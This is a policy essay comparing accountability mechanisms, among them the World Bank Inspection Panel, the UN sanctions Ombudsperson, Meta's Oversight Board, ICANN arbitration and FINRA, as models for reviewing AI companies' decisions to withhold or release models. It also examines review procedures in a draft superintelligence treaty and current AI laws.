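In the 1980s the World Bank lent India money for a huge dam on the Narmada River. The people the dam would displace protested, and in 1992 a review commissioned by the Bank found that the Bank had neglected its own rules on resettlement. The next year the Bank's Board created the three-member Inspection Panel, the first body of its kind at a multilateral development bank. According to *What World Bank reforms mean for its watchdog* (Edwards, 2023), all the other such banks now have something modelled on it.

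Two or more people in the borrowing country can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel if they believe that a Bank project has harmed them or is likely to. They don't need their government's permission, but they must have raised the problem with Bank staff first. They must also trace the harm to the Bank's failure to follow its own policies, such as those on public consultation and resettlement. The Panel does not judge whether the project was a good idea, so people harmed by a project on which the Bank followed all its policies have no grounds for a complaint.

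Once the World Bank's Inspection Panel registers a complaint, the Bank's management responds in writing and the Panel advises the Board on whether to investigate. The Panel reported that in April 2026 the Board approved its recommendations to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forestry project in Indonesia. After an investigation, the Panel sends its findings to the Board, management proposes what to do about them, and the Board decides. The Panel can find that the Bank broke its rules, but it cannot award compensation or choose any other remedy.

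By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, by Bradlow and David Hunter. That is fewer than six a year, and only a minority have led to a full investigation. The number of complaints may be low partly because few people know the Panel exists. Edwards quotes Dyhia Belhabib, who runs an organisation that investigates crime at sea, as calling the assumption that communities have heard of it "pretty bold". An AI company could easily avoid this problem by telling every rejected applicant where to complain.

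The outcomes have varied. The Panel's first case concerned a dam in Nepal, from which the Bank withdrew in 1995. Bradlow counts as a success the case of a road project in Uganda that had put women and children at risk. In Togo, the Panel found that staff had failed to foresee how a scheme to stop coastal erosion might harm people who fished for a living. But in 2000, after the Panel criticised a plan to resettle farmers in western China, the Chinese government withdrew its loan request and said it would fund the project itself, so the Panel had affected the Bank's decision without protecting the people who might be harmed.

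Edwards reports that many Bank staff fear review bodies. That fear gives them a reason to avoid difficult projects, even valuable ones. The Panel cannot hear complaints about projects that never began, so a village cannot complain to it if the Bank refuses to fund a clinic there.

### The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman

The Panel covers lending to governments. In 1999 the World Bank Group created the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) to hear complaints about its International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies, and its agency that insures foreign investors. Anyone a project harms or may harm can complain. The CAO can mediate, or it can investigate whether the institution followed its policies. As with the Panel, its findings go to a board, which also considers management's response.

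In early 2022 the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) began looking into six lenders in Cambodia that the International Finance Corporation (IFC) had financed. Eighteen borrowers complained of predatory loans and aggressive debt collection. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) reports that the IFC's management tried to stop the investigation in 2023, arguing that it was outside the CAO's remit, but later withdrew its objection. In October 2025 the CAO sent the Board a 142-page report. The report, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026), found that the IFC "did not comply with its Sustainability Policy obligations". The harms included lost land, hunger and an increased risk of suicide, according to the Bank Information Center's *BIC's Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability*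 (2026).

Management replied that the policies did not apply to microfinance, and this time the Board agreed. In its statement of 24 June 2026, the Board recognised "no policy noncompliance" but approved help for the 18 borrowers (IFC, 2026). A local facilitator would help them seek easier repayment terms, and the IFC would support a new financial ombudsman in Cambodia. The CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day.

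The CAO (2026) published the Board's instructions on its website twelve days after the Board's statement. The CAO had to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda, and take no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. It also had to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help without an investigation.

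The borrowers may therefore get most of what they need, but only because the Board chose to help them "on an exceptional basis". The Bank Information Center points out that a finding of non-compliance would have obliged management to draw up a plan. Such a finding would also have given later complainants a precedent. An AI company could similarly give access quietly to an applicant who complained, while denying that it had broken any rule and leaving similar applicants without access.

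The Board may have been right about the policy, since a reviewer can stretch a rule beyond what it was meant to cover. The Board has also promised to consider consumer protection when it next updates the policy. But the question of scope came up in 2023, and someone independent could have settled it then. Instead, the complainants waited more than two years for findings, and the Board then set the findings aside based on its own answer to that question.

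Boards can also weaken a review by delaying it. In 2025 ICIJ reported that the IFC's Board had held back a critical CAO report on a rubber company in Liberia for over a year. A review body for AI would be better protected from such delays if it had the right to publish its findings by a fixed date, after removing any dangerous details.

### *Jam v. IFC*

Some people the CAO could not help have gone to court. The IFC lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, in the Indian state of Gujarat, and in 2013 the CAO found serious failings in the IFC's supervision of the project. Bradlow lists the case among the failures because the IFC ignored the finding. In 2015 local fishermen and farmers sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based.

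The IFC claimed immunity under an American law of 1945, which gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but American law has since allowed people to sue them over commercial activities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that the 1945 law gives international organisations the immunity that foreign governments have today, not the immunity they had in 1945, so the IFC did not have absolute immunity.

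The villagers still lost. To use the commercial exception, a plaintiff must base the suit on commercial activity carried on in the United States or closely connected to it. A federal judge held in 2020 that this suit was really about how the plant was built and run in India. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. Over seven years, the villagers changed the law on immunity, but no court decided whether the IFC was responsible for their losses.

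AI companies have no such immunity, so the case matters more for proposals to give an international authority control over advanced AI. The treaty creating that authority would probably protect it from lawsuits. The treaty would therefore also need to give people a way to seek review if they lost out because the authority wrongly blocked a useful system.

### The merger of the Bank's review bodies

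On 8 June 2026 the Boards of the World Bank Group voted to merge the Inspection Panel, the CAO and a separate mediation service into one Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) announced the decision the next day and expects one body to be less fragmented and easier for complainants to navigate. This is plausible because, as Bradlow notes, when the Group's institutions work together more, people may not know which institution's policies apply to a project or which body to approach.

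Critics doubted that the World Bank needed to merge its three accountability mechanisms. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, which represents people harmed by development projects, read a task force's draft report as showing that the existing bodies were "generally working well" (Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*). Bradlow, who helped to establish the Panel, proposed two bodies instead, one for investigations and one for mediation. He wanted to keep three members on the investigating body because management would find it harder to pressure three people than one.

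In Urgewald's *We Fear the Demise of Accountability at the World Bank Group* (2026), campaign groups were more flexible about the structure. They could accept losing the three-member panel if the new body was as independent and effective as the old ones, and they asked the Board to give the Panel and the CAO's investigators a year to propose a merger. The Board voted without waiting for that proposal. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger*, the Bank published the task force's final report only after the vote and had not yet written the rules for the new body. The Bank promised "non-regression", meaning that those rules should be no weaker than the old ones.

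The Bank also promised that the merger would affect no pending case. Less than four weeks later, the CAO announced the suspension of ten cases. The Board ordered the suspension because of the microfinance dispute, not the merger, so it did not strictly break the promise, but the effect on a borrower whose case was suspended would have been much the same.

The new body will have a single head, who is appointed by the Boards and does not answer to management. The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026) reported in November that the Boards had chosen Um Woo-chong, a former senior manager at the Asian Development Bank. He takes office on 18 January 2027.

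Bradlow had argued that the investigators could be independent only if the Board appointed them and they reported to nobody else. That would protect them from management, but the Board itself overruled the CAO in June. A reviewer of AI decisions who reported only to the company's directors would face the same difficulty, since the directors may have approved the decision under review.

### The UN Ombudsperson and the *Kadi* judgments

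The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to Al-Qaida or Islamic State (ISIL). Member states must freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and listed people cannot travel abroad. A committee of the Council's fifteen members manages the list. For years, removing a name required all fifteen to agree, so any one government could block a removal without giving public reasons.

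In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The European Union copied the list into its own law, and Kadi challenged that law in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a real chance to answer it. The court had no power over the Security Council, but if European judges kept striking down the EU's rules, the Council's sanctions would stop working in a large part of the world.

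The Council created an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after the judgment. At first she could gather information and set out the arguments, but she could not recommend an outcome, and each committee member kept a veto. In September 2010 another EU court ruled for Kadi and found that the new procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection. Less than nine months later, in Resolution 1989, the Council gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real force. Other courts and human rights bodies had also criticised the list, so *Kadi* was not the only cause, though the timing suggests it mattered a great deal.

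Under Resolution 1989, the Ombudsperson studies a petition, questions the petitioner and assesses whether current information provides a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. If she recommends removal, the name comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering her report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. If they do not agree, any member can refer the case to the full Security Council, which then has 60 days to decide while the sanctions stay in force.

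This reverses the old veto, which let a single government keep someone on the list. Now that government has to persuade fourteen others or take the dispute to the Council, a more public and political forum. In its first decade under the new rule, the committee never overruled a recommendation to remove a name, and no member referred one to the Council. By the early 2020s the office had accepted about 100 petitions, and most of the cases it had completed ended in removal. Kadi came off the list through this process in October 2012, and the following year the EU's top court upheld his second victory.

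The procedure also gives governments a reason to share evidence. If a government withholds the intelligence behind a listing, the Ombudsperson may find no credible basis for the listing and recommend removal.

The Ombudsperson still lacks some of a judge's protections. Holders of the post have worked on consultants' contracts, without the security that judges on a permanent court have. Petitioners do not see all the evidence, and people on most other UN sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson also cannot hear a complaint that the committee wrongly left a dangerous person off the list.

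### Disputes in a superintelligence treaty

Two recent proposals for controlling advanced AI include their own review procedures. One is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would stop the development of AI much smarter than people until such AI could be built safely. It would ban the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement.

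Under Article XI, any member state can raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to decide. The Council can have the treaty's technical body gather evidence and hold closed sessions with experts. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violating state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range up to military strikes on AI facilities.

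The deadlines are short because Scher and colleagues want states to wait for a ruling before they resort to force. They based the procedure partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. Under that convention, an inspection that one state demands goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, but the draft requires consensus in its own Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities.

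Only states can bring concerns under Article XI, so a hospital could not use it to complain that someone had wrongly withheld a system. A government might argue on the hospital's behalf that officials had wrongly refused to approve a training run, because the article covers any concern about how the agreement works in practice. But the remedies it lists would all restrict AI further or punish a state, and none would order officials to approve the run. The draft lets the owners of existing models decide who can access them.

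Under other articles, researchers and organisations can ask the technical body to clarify or change the limits on research, which might allow a project that the rules had restricted by mistake. The Executive Council must also review each Protective Action afterwards and can penalise a state whose action was unnecessary or disproportionate. This is a review of excessive caution, but the AI project would already have been attacked, and the review does not cover refusals of access.

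Scher and colleagues recognise that overzealous officials could impose restrictions with little or no benefit. They accept the loss of some useful AI because they believe that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. Someone who shares that belief may reasonably want the remedies to favour restriction, but the belief is a weaker reason to deny a hearing to a hospital that wants to use an older model the treaty already permits.

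### Audits of a government AGI project

The second proposal concerns a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should start one.

She would have an internal audit team check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether those rules worked. A special inspector general like the one who oversaw American spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan could lead the team. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people who wanted to proceed would not also be measuring the danger.

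A civilian board of technical experts would sit above both. Hastings-Woodhouse considered modeling it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Department of Energy must respond to the Safety Board's recommendations but need not accept them, so the Safety Board is in much the same position as the Inspection Panel. She chose a stronger version, in which Congress would give the new board binding power. The project could not start a major training run or use a new model internally unless a supermajority of the board approved.

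Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel of three people outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having a representative present the case, and they could appeal. This arrangement borrows from a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It is the closest either proposal comes to review of a particular decision at an individual's request.

The procedure would not help outsiders such as the hospital, which has no standing, and it covers only safety concerns. An employee might argue that withholding a defensive model was unsafe because hospitals would remain open to attack, but the panel could easily decide that this was a question of strategy. The board would have the same difficulty, since Hastings-Woodhouse wants to confine it to technical safety. It could stop the project from using a model but would have no stated duty to consider whether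 anyone outside the project should have it.

Her plan for emergencies puts some limit on caution. Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but the longer the halt, the more senior the people who would have to approve it. A restriction on access could work the same way. A junior official could refuse an applicant for a week, but only a named senior official could extend the refusal to three months.

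### Borrowing for decisions about AI

The Inspection Panel's best feature for AI is that people who are harmed can complain without going through a government, as an applicant refused access to an AI system could. The Panel checks whether the institution followed its own policies, and that test would also suit a company that publishes its criteria for access. But the company could get around this test by writing a policy so vague that no refusal could violate it. Because of what happened in the Cambodian case, a charter should also let the reviewers decide whether a policy covers a complaint.

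The UN's rule would need more adaptation. Suppose a panel recommended that Anthropic admit a hospital programmer to a restricted model. If the company's directors had to approve the recommendation, they could defeat it by never putting it on the agenda. If it took effect after ten days unless they unanimously rejected it, they would have to vote to block it. But a handful of directors with the same duties to one company will agree far more easily than fifteen governments, some of them rivals. Recommendations would be harder to block if the vote went to an industry body whose members compete, although those members might welcome the chance to force a rival to admit customers, or might all protect one another.

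The Security Council also changed its sanctions rules under pressure from European courts whose cooperation it needed. AI companies depend on others too, including the insurers and cloud providers that Rosenbacke and colleagues want to enlist. If several large providers refused to work with companies that ignored review findings, they might exert similar pressure. Meta's Oversight Board, a private body, has no comparable outside court backing its policy advice.

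The international timetables would be too slow for AI. The Ombudsperson normally spends about four months gathering information and two more on discussions and a report, so with the 60-day wait a case takes around eight months. That is tolerable when the alternative is an indefinite asset freeze. The World Bank's complainants may wait years, but help can still be worth having because people who have lost their land need a livelihood for the rest of their lives. Access to a restricted AI model loses value much faster as competitors catch up, so a hospital that won after eight months might gain very little. The draft treaty's five-day deadline is closer to what an applicant needs, at least for the company's first answer.

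The UN can also let a recommendation to remove a name from the list take effect by default, because it can put the name back, although money spent in the meantime may be gone. The same default would suit access to a hosted model, which a company can cut off later. A recommendation to publish a model's weights should be treated as refused if no one responds to it, because the company can't recall them.

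## How review bodies over private institutions have worked

Private institutions lack the World Bank's immunity, so a court can enforce a reviewer's decision against them if a contract or a statute allows it. Meta's Oversight Board has little legal backing of this kind and relies on the company's public promise to follow its decisions. The bylaws of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, let arbitrators make binding decisions about its conduct. FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms, acts under a federal statute, and the firms it punishes can appeal to a government agency and then to a federal court.

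### Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board

The Board took its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes their post from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, or when they want Meta to remove another person's post. According to Lawfare's *General Documents*, users must first get a final decision from Meta and then have 15 days to appeal. Meta can also refer cases to the Board.

Meta's Oversight Board can reverse decisions to remove posts and decisions to leave them up. It restored a post showing the assassination of a Mexican mayoral candidate because seeing it was in the public interest. It also overruled Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Board members can view a removed post, whereas a panel reviewing a decision to withhold an AI system would have to estimate the value of the access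 that the company refused.

Meta's Oversight Board hears very few of the appeals it receives. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that the Board has published just over 200 decisions in more than five years, out of millions of requests. Decisions can take months, although the Board can issue one faster in an emergency. A panel for AI would probably receive far fewer complaints, so it could hear a much larger share of them.

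The Board rules mainly on posts, but in 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts while criticising the lack of an end date. In June 2026 it ruled for the first time on a permanently disabled account. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board called for clearer information and a fair appeals process. A hospital refused access to a model would want something similar. But the case was part of a pilot, and in December 2025 Board co-chair Paolo Carozza had said it was too soon to say whether users would ever get a regular way to appeal suspensions.

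Meta has publicly committed to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on posts, as Meta's *Further asked questions* explains. The Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta has kept that promise. The Board has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could easily notice a breach, since anyone can see whether a post has been restored.

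*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, is more sceptical. It argues that the Board's rulings "technically bind no one" and that the Board exists at Meta's whim. Indeed, a user whom Meta ignored would probably have no claim in court.

Obeying a ruling to restore one post also costs Meta almost nothing, and giving one hospital access to a restricted model might cost an AI company little more. Withdrawing a flagship model could cost it billions. Meta's good record on single posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would keep its promise to obey a ruling to withdraw such a model.

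### How many recommendations Meta has adopted

Meta may decline the Oversight Board's policy recommendations, but must respond to them within 60 days. The Board claims in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations.

The Board has elsewhere described a very similar figure more cautiously. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, or about 235. That total includes those still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. Yoshino and Lemos, the two Board members who want AI companies to set up similar bodies, write in Tech Policy Press that Meta adopted roughly 75 per cent "either whole or in part".

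Meta's figures are not directly comparable with the Board's 74 per cent. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, announced that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 but gave no adoption rate. A year earlier, Turner had reported that Meta had committed to, or was assessing the feasibility of, 80 per cent of 292 recommendations. That 80 per cent includes recommendations that Meta was still assessing and might eventually reject.

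Meta and the Oversight Board also disagree about when a recommendation is complete. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "complete" as fully or partly implemented in line with Meta's own response. The Board often sets a test in advance and asks Meta for proof that it has met it.

One dispute concerned CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow posts on Meta's platforms until the company shut it down. The Board recommended that Meta admit former users to the replacement within three weeks of their applications. It would consider this done when Meta supplied a full list of those users and showed that it had admitted at least 75 per cent of them on time. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation complete.

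Meta's progress list for the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, some of which combine similar recommendations from the Oversight Board. Meta marked 21 complete, 49 in progress and 17 long term, and planned no further updates on the other two. Some of the entries marked complete were only partly implemented. The Board cannot always check such claims because Meta does not always provide the internal data the Board asks for, according to Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*.

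A panel for AI could reduce this problem by including a measurable test in each recommendation and securing the right to the data needed to check it beforehand. For example, it might ask a company to decide nine in ten hospital applications within 30 days. The company could still decline, but it would find it harder to claim it had followed the recommendation just by building a better application form.

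Some of the Board's advice clearly changed what Meta did. The Board argued that a slogan from Iran's 2022 protests meant "down with Khamenei" and was not a credible threat. Meta agreed to allow it during the protests, and Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same accounts.

The Board also examined cross-check, a programme revealed by a whistleblower that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta could remove them. The Board made 32 recommendations, including clearer criteria for who qualified, and Meta changed how it compiled and audited the list of users. Meta also achieved a 96 per cent cut in the time it took to resolve 90 per cent of the cases in the queue. An AI company's list of trusted partners raises similar questions about who gets special treatment and why.

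Meta has kept some of its largest decisions from its Oversight Board, which can issue formal opinions on general policy only when Meta requests them. In January 2025, Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its hate-speech rules without consulting the Board. In April, the Board used rulings on individual posts to criticise the changes as hasty.

Later that year Meta did ask for advice on using Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, outside the United States. In September 2026 it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test first, but was still waiting for a report it had requested on how Meta would judge the risks in each country. If an AI company could similarly choose which releases its reviewer saw, it could send only the easy cases.

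### Who pays the Board, and who else may use it

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust and has given it more than $280 million. Reports differ on the size of Meta's 2024 pledge. CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* puts it at $30 million or more a year for three years, and BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* at $35 million or more.

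An irrevocable trust does not guarantee that the funder will keep paying into it. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. On 28 May, the Board announced that new money from Meta would cover its work through 2028, but did not disclose the amount. No evidence shows that Meta was punishing the Board for its rulings, and the company was cutting other costs to pay for AI. But the Board still depends on Meta's willingness to fund it after 2028.

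Other customers would make the Board less dependent on Meta. Engadget reports that some AI companies have said privately that they would be open to working with it. That would require Meta's consent to change the Board's legal documents. Talks began in autumn 2025, and Meta had declined to move forward by the following spring. Board members have seen confidential details of Meta's systems, and Meta competes with the companies they might advise.

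The Board has kept addressing the AI industry anyway. In July it published a study suggesting that leading AI models might restrict free expression (Bell, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, 2026). In October it sent developers an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). No AI company is known to have signed up. If one founds its own panel, the charter should let other companies join without the founder's permission.

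### Arbitration over domain names

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, decides who runs each ending of an internet address, such as .org. In 2012 it took applications for new endings. Only one applicant can run each ending. Applicants had to give up the right to sue ICANN over its decisions, but they could use its Independent Review Process, in which a panel of outside arbitrators, usually three, hears claims from people harmed by an ICANN decision.

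The panel asks whether ICANN followed its own articles and bylaws, which require it to apply its policies neutrally and fairly. Under the present rules, the panel looks at the facts afresh, but when a claim concerns the directors' duties, it must accept any reasonable business judgement they made. ICANN pays for the process, and each side normally pays its own lawyers.

At first ICANN treated the panels' findings as advice. The first panel to decide a case, over .xxx in 2010, agreed that its ruling did not bind ICANN, but found for the applicant. ICANN approved .xxx the following year. Bylaws that took effect on 1 October 2016 made panel decisions final and binding, so a winner can ask a court to enforce one as an arbitration award. The US government gave up its supervision of ICANN's central functions the same day, and the businesses, governments and user groups involved in ICANN had wanted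 a stronger check on its board first.

DotConnectAfrica, a charitable trust, applied to ICANN to run the internet domain .africa, but the African Union backed a rival. In June 2013 ICANN stopped the trust's application because a committee of governments had advised against it. The trust took the case to an independent review panel that October. In May 2014 the panel told ICANN not to hand over the domain while the case was under way. In July 2015, 21 months after the case began, it ruled that ICANN should have looked into the governments' advice before following it.

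ICANN resumed work on the application, found that it lacked the required support from African governments, and refused it again in February 2016. The rival got .africa a year later. DotConnectAfrica also sued. It had earlier persuaded the panel that the panel's ruling must be binding because applicants could not go to court, and in 2021 a California appeals court held it to that position and ruled against it.

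The retailer Amazon applied for the .amazon domain, and Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region they share. ICANN refused the application in May 2014. Amazon took the refusal to an independent review panel in March 2016 and won in July 2017. The panel found that ICANN's board had deferred to governments without judging for itself whether there was a good public-policy reason to refuse, and recommended that the board promptly decide again. ICANN spent much of the next two years looking for a compromise before approving the application in 2019. Amazon got the domain in 2020.

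Nu Dotco won an auction for the .web domain in July 2016 for $135 million, with money from Verisign, the company that runs .com. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this undisclosed arrangement broke the rules. It began its case under the new binding procedure in November 2018 and won in May 2021, after 30 months rather than the six that the bylaws set as a target.

The panel found that ICANN had wrongly failed to decide whether Nu Dotco broke the rules. But it refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or give the domain to Afilias, because ICANN had more expertise and should decide first. In April 2023 ICANN's board found no violation. Afilias, by then renamed Altanovo, started a second case in July, seven years after the auction.

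All three complainants won their reviews, but only Amazon obtained the domain. The rulings sent each case back for a new decision by the institution that had made the original mistake.

A wrongful refusal of access to AI is in one respect easier to correct than the .africa decision, since only one applicant could be given that domain. A company can give a hospital access to a hosted model without taking it away from anyone else. A panel could therefore order supervised access immediately, while the company reconsidered the application. It could also forbid the company to rely again on a reason the panel had rejected.

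### FINRA and the power to exclude

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, whose fees pay for most of its work. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

When FINRA's staff accuse a firm or broker of misconduct, a hearing panel decides the case. The panel usually consists of a hearing officer and two people from the industry. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which includes members from outside the industry. A firm or broker that FINRA has punished can then appeal to the SEC, which reviews the evidence independently and can cancel or reduce a penalty but not increase it. The last step is usually a federal appeals court, which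 accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

FINRA can enforce its penalties because it can suspend or expel a firm, or bar a broker from working for any member firm. An expelled firm cannot continue in the business because the law requires membership.

Fines can be hard to enforce. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court in New York held that FINRA cannot sue to collect them. FINRA's predecessor had opened the case in 1998, and in 2002 its appeals council upheld a fine of about $1 million, the expulsion of Fiero's firm and his lifetime bar from the industry. After that, FINRA had no further penalty to threaten him with if he did not pay.

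In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably may not impose its strongest penalty, expelling a firm, before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise without official supervision.

The statute also covers some refusals. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal to the SEC, which can order FINRA to admit it. That order is enforceable, but it corrects a refusal by the regulator, and FINRA does not generally make a brokerage firm accept a customer. Existing customers can require a firm to arbitrate a dispute, and FINRA can suspend a firm that fails to pay an award.

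Hassabis's proposed standards body for AI, which he modelled on FINRA, would need some of FINRA's legal backing before its decisions had the same force. Congress would have to make membership a condition of offering frontier models in the United States, because otherwise a company that disliked a ruling could leave. A federal agency would have to approve the body's rules and hear appeals, probably before any expulsion took effect, and the courts would have to be able to review the agency's decisions.

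The condition would also have to cover internal use. An expelled brokerage firm loses its business with the public, but an AI company barred only from selling a model could keep using it to build the next one. A close copy of FINRA also would not help a hospital that a member had refused access to a model. To help the hospital, the law would have to give applicants a right to complain about members' refusals and let the body order supervised access.

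### What went with compliance

| | Oversight Board | ICANN's review panels | FINRA's disciplinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Meta's public promise | Bylaws and arbitration law | Federal statute |
| Funding | Meta, through a trust | ICANN pays for the process | Mainly members' fees |
| Who can bring a case | Users, and Meta | People harmed by a breach of the bylaws | FINRA's staff; those punished can appeal |
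| Speed | Often months | 16 to 30 months in the three cases | More than four years in *Fiero*, before any court |
| Remedy | A post goes up or comes down; advice on policy | Usually a fresh decision | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Record | Meta reportedly obeys rulings but adopts much advice only in part | ICANN reconsidered each time; one complainant in three got the domain | Firms that want to stay in business have strong reason to comply |

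Institutions complied most fully when an order was specific and outsiders could see whether they had obeyed. Meta restores posts when the Oversight Board tells it to, but it can call a broad recommendation complete after doing only part of it. Compliance was also more common when it demanded little of the institution. ICANN could comply with its panels by reconsidering a decision, and it remained free to reach the same answer. Of these bodies, FINRA is best able to enforce burdensome orders, because a firm that refuses can lose its business.

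Legal force only partly explains which decisions have been obeyed. Meta obeys rulings that users probably could not enforce, and ICANN approved .xxx after an advisory ruling. But ICANN refused .africa again after a panel had declared that the panel's decisions were binding, and the owner in *Fiero* did not pay a fine that a regulator had imposed under a federal statute.

Three cases are too few to isolate a cause. FINRA differs from the Oversight Board in its legal powers, its age, its industry and what its members stand to lose, and any of these might explain the difference in compliance. Much of the evidence about Meta also comes from Meta and the Board, which both benefit if the arrangement looks successful. Comparing decisions within one institution would be more informative. Sorting the Board's 300-odd recommendations by how much each would cost Meta, then independently checking which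 ones Meta had carried out, would give critics of AI companies a better idea of how well a company keeps its promises when doing so is expensive.

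## Which remedies can be enforced under today's AI rules

Brokerage firms obey FINRA because a federal statute gives it authority over them. The AI laws now in force give a few public bodies similar authority, but almost entirely to act against dangerous releases or misleading claims. None gives a hospital a general right to challenge a company that denies it access to a model.

The table covers the main AI rules and one older consumer law that states now use against AI companies. The refusal column leaves out government orders such as the export controls on Fable 5.

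| Rule | Who can challenge a release | Who can challenge a refusal | What can be ordered | Who enforces it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers in force since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Nobody | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | European Commission | EU courts |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general | State courts |
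| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | State courts |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | State courts |
| California's unfair competition law | State attorney general, and people who lost money or property | The same, if the refusal involved an unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Injunctions and repayment; penalties in state cases | Courts | State courts |
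| White House accord, signed 29 September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | The companies themselves | None |

### Withdrawing a model in the EU

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Under the official text of the provision, the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

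A company can be fined for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, a copy of the Act's penalty provisions. It can also be fined for refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

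Article 93 also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

Under the EU AI Act, providers have more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department's letter gave it neither a hearing nor an appeal. Article 94 extends to AI providers the procedural rights that EU product law gives other businesses. The Commission must state its reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for a reply. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer before imposing a fine.

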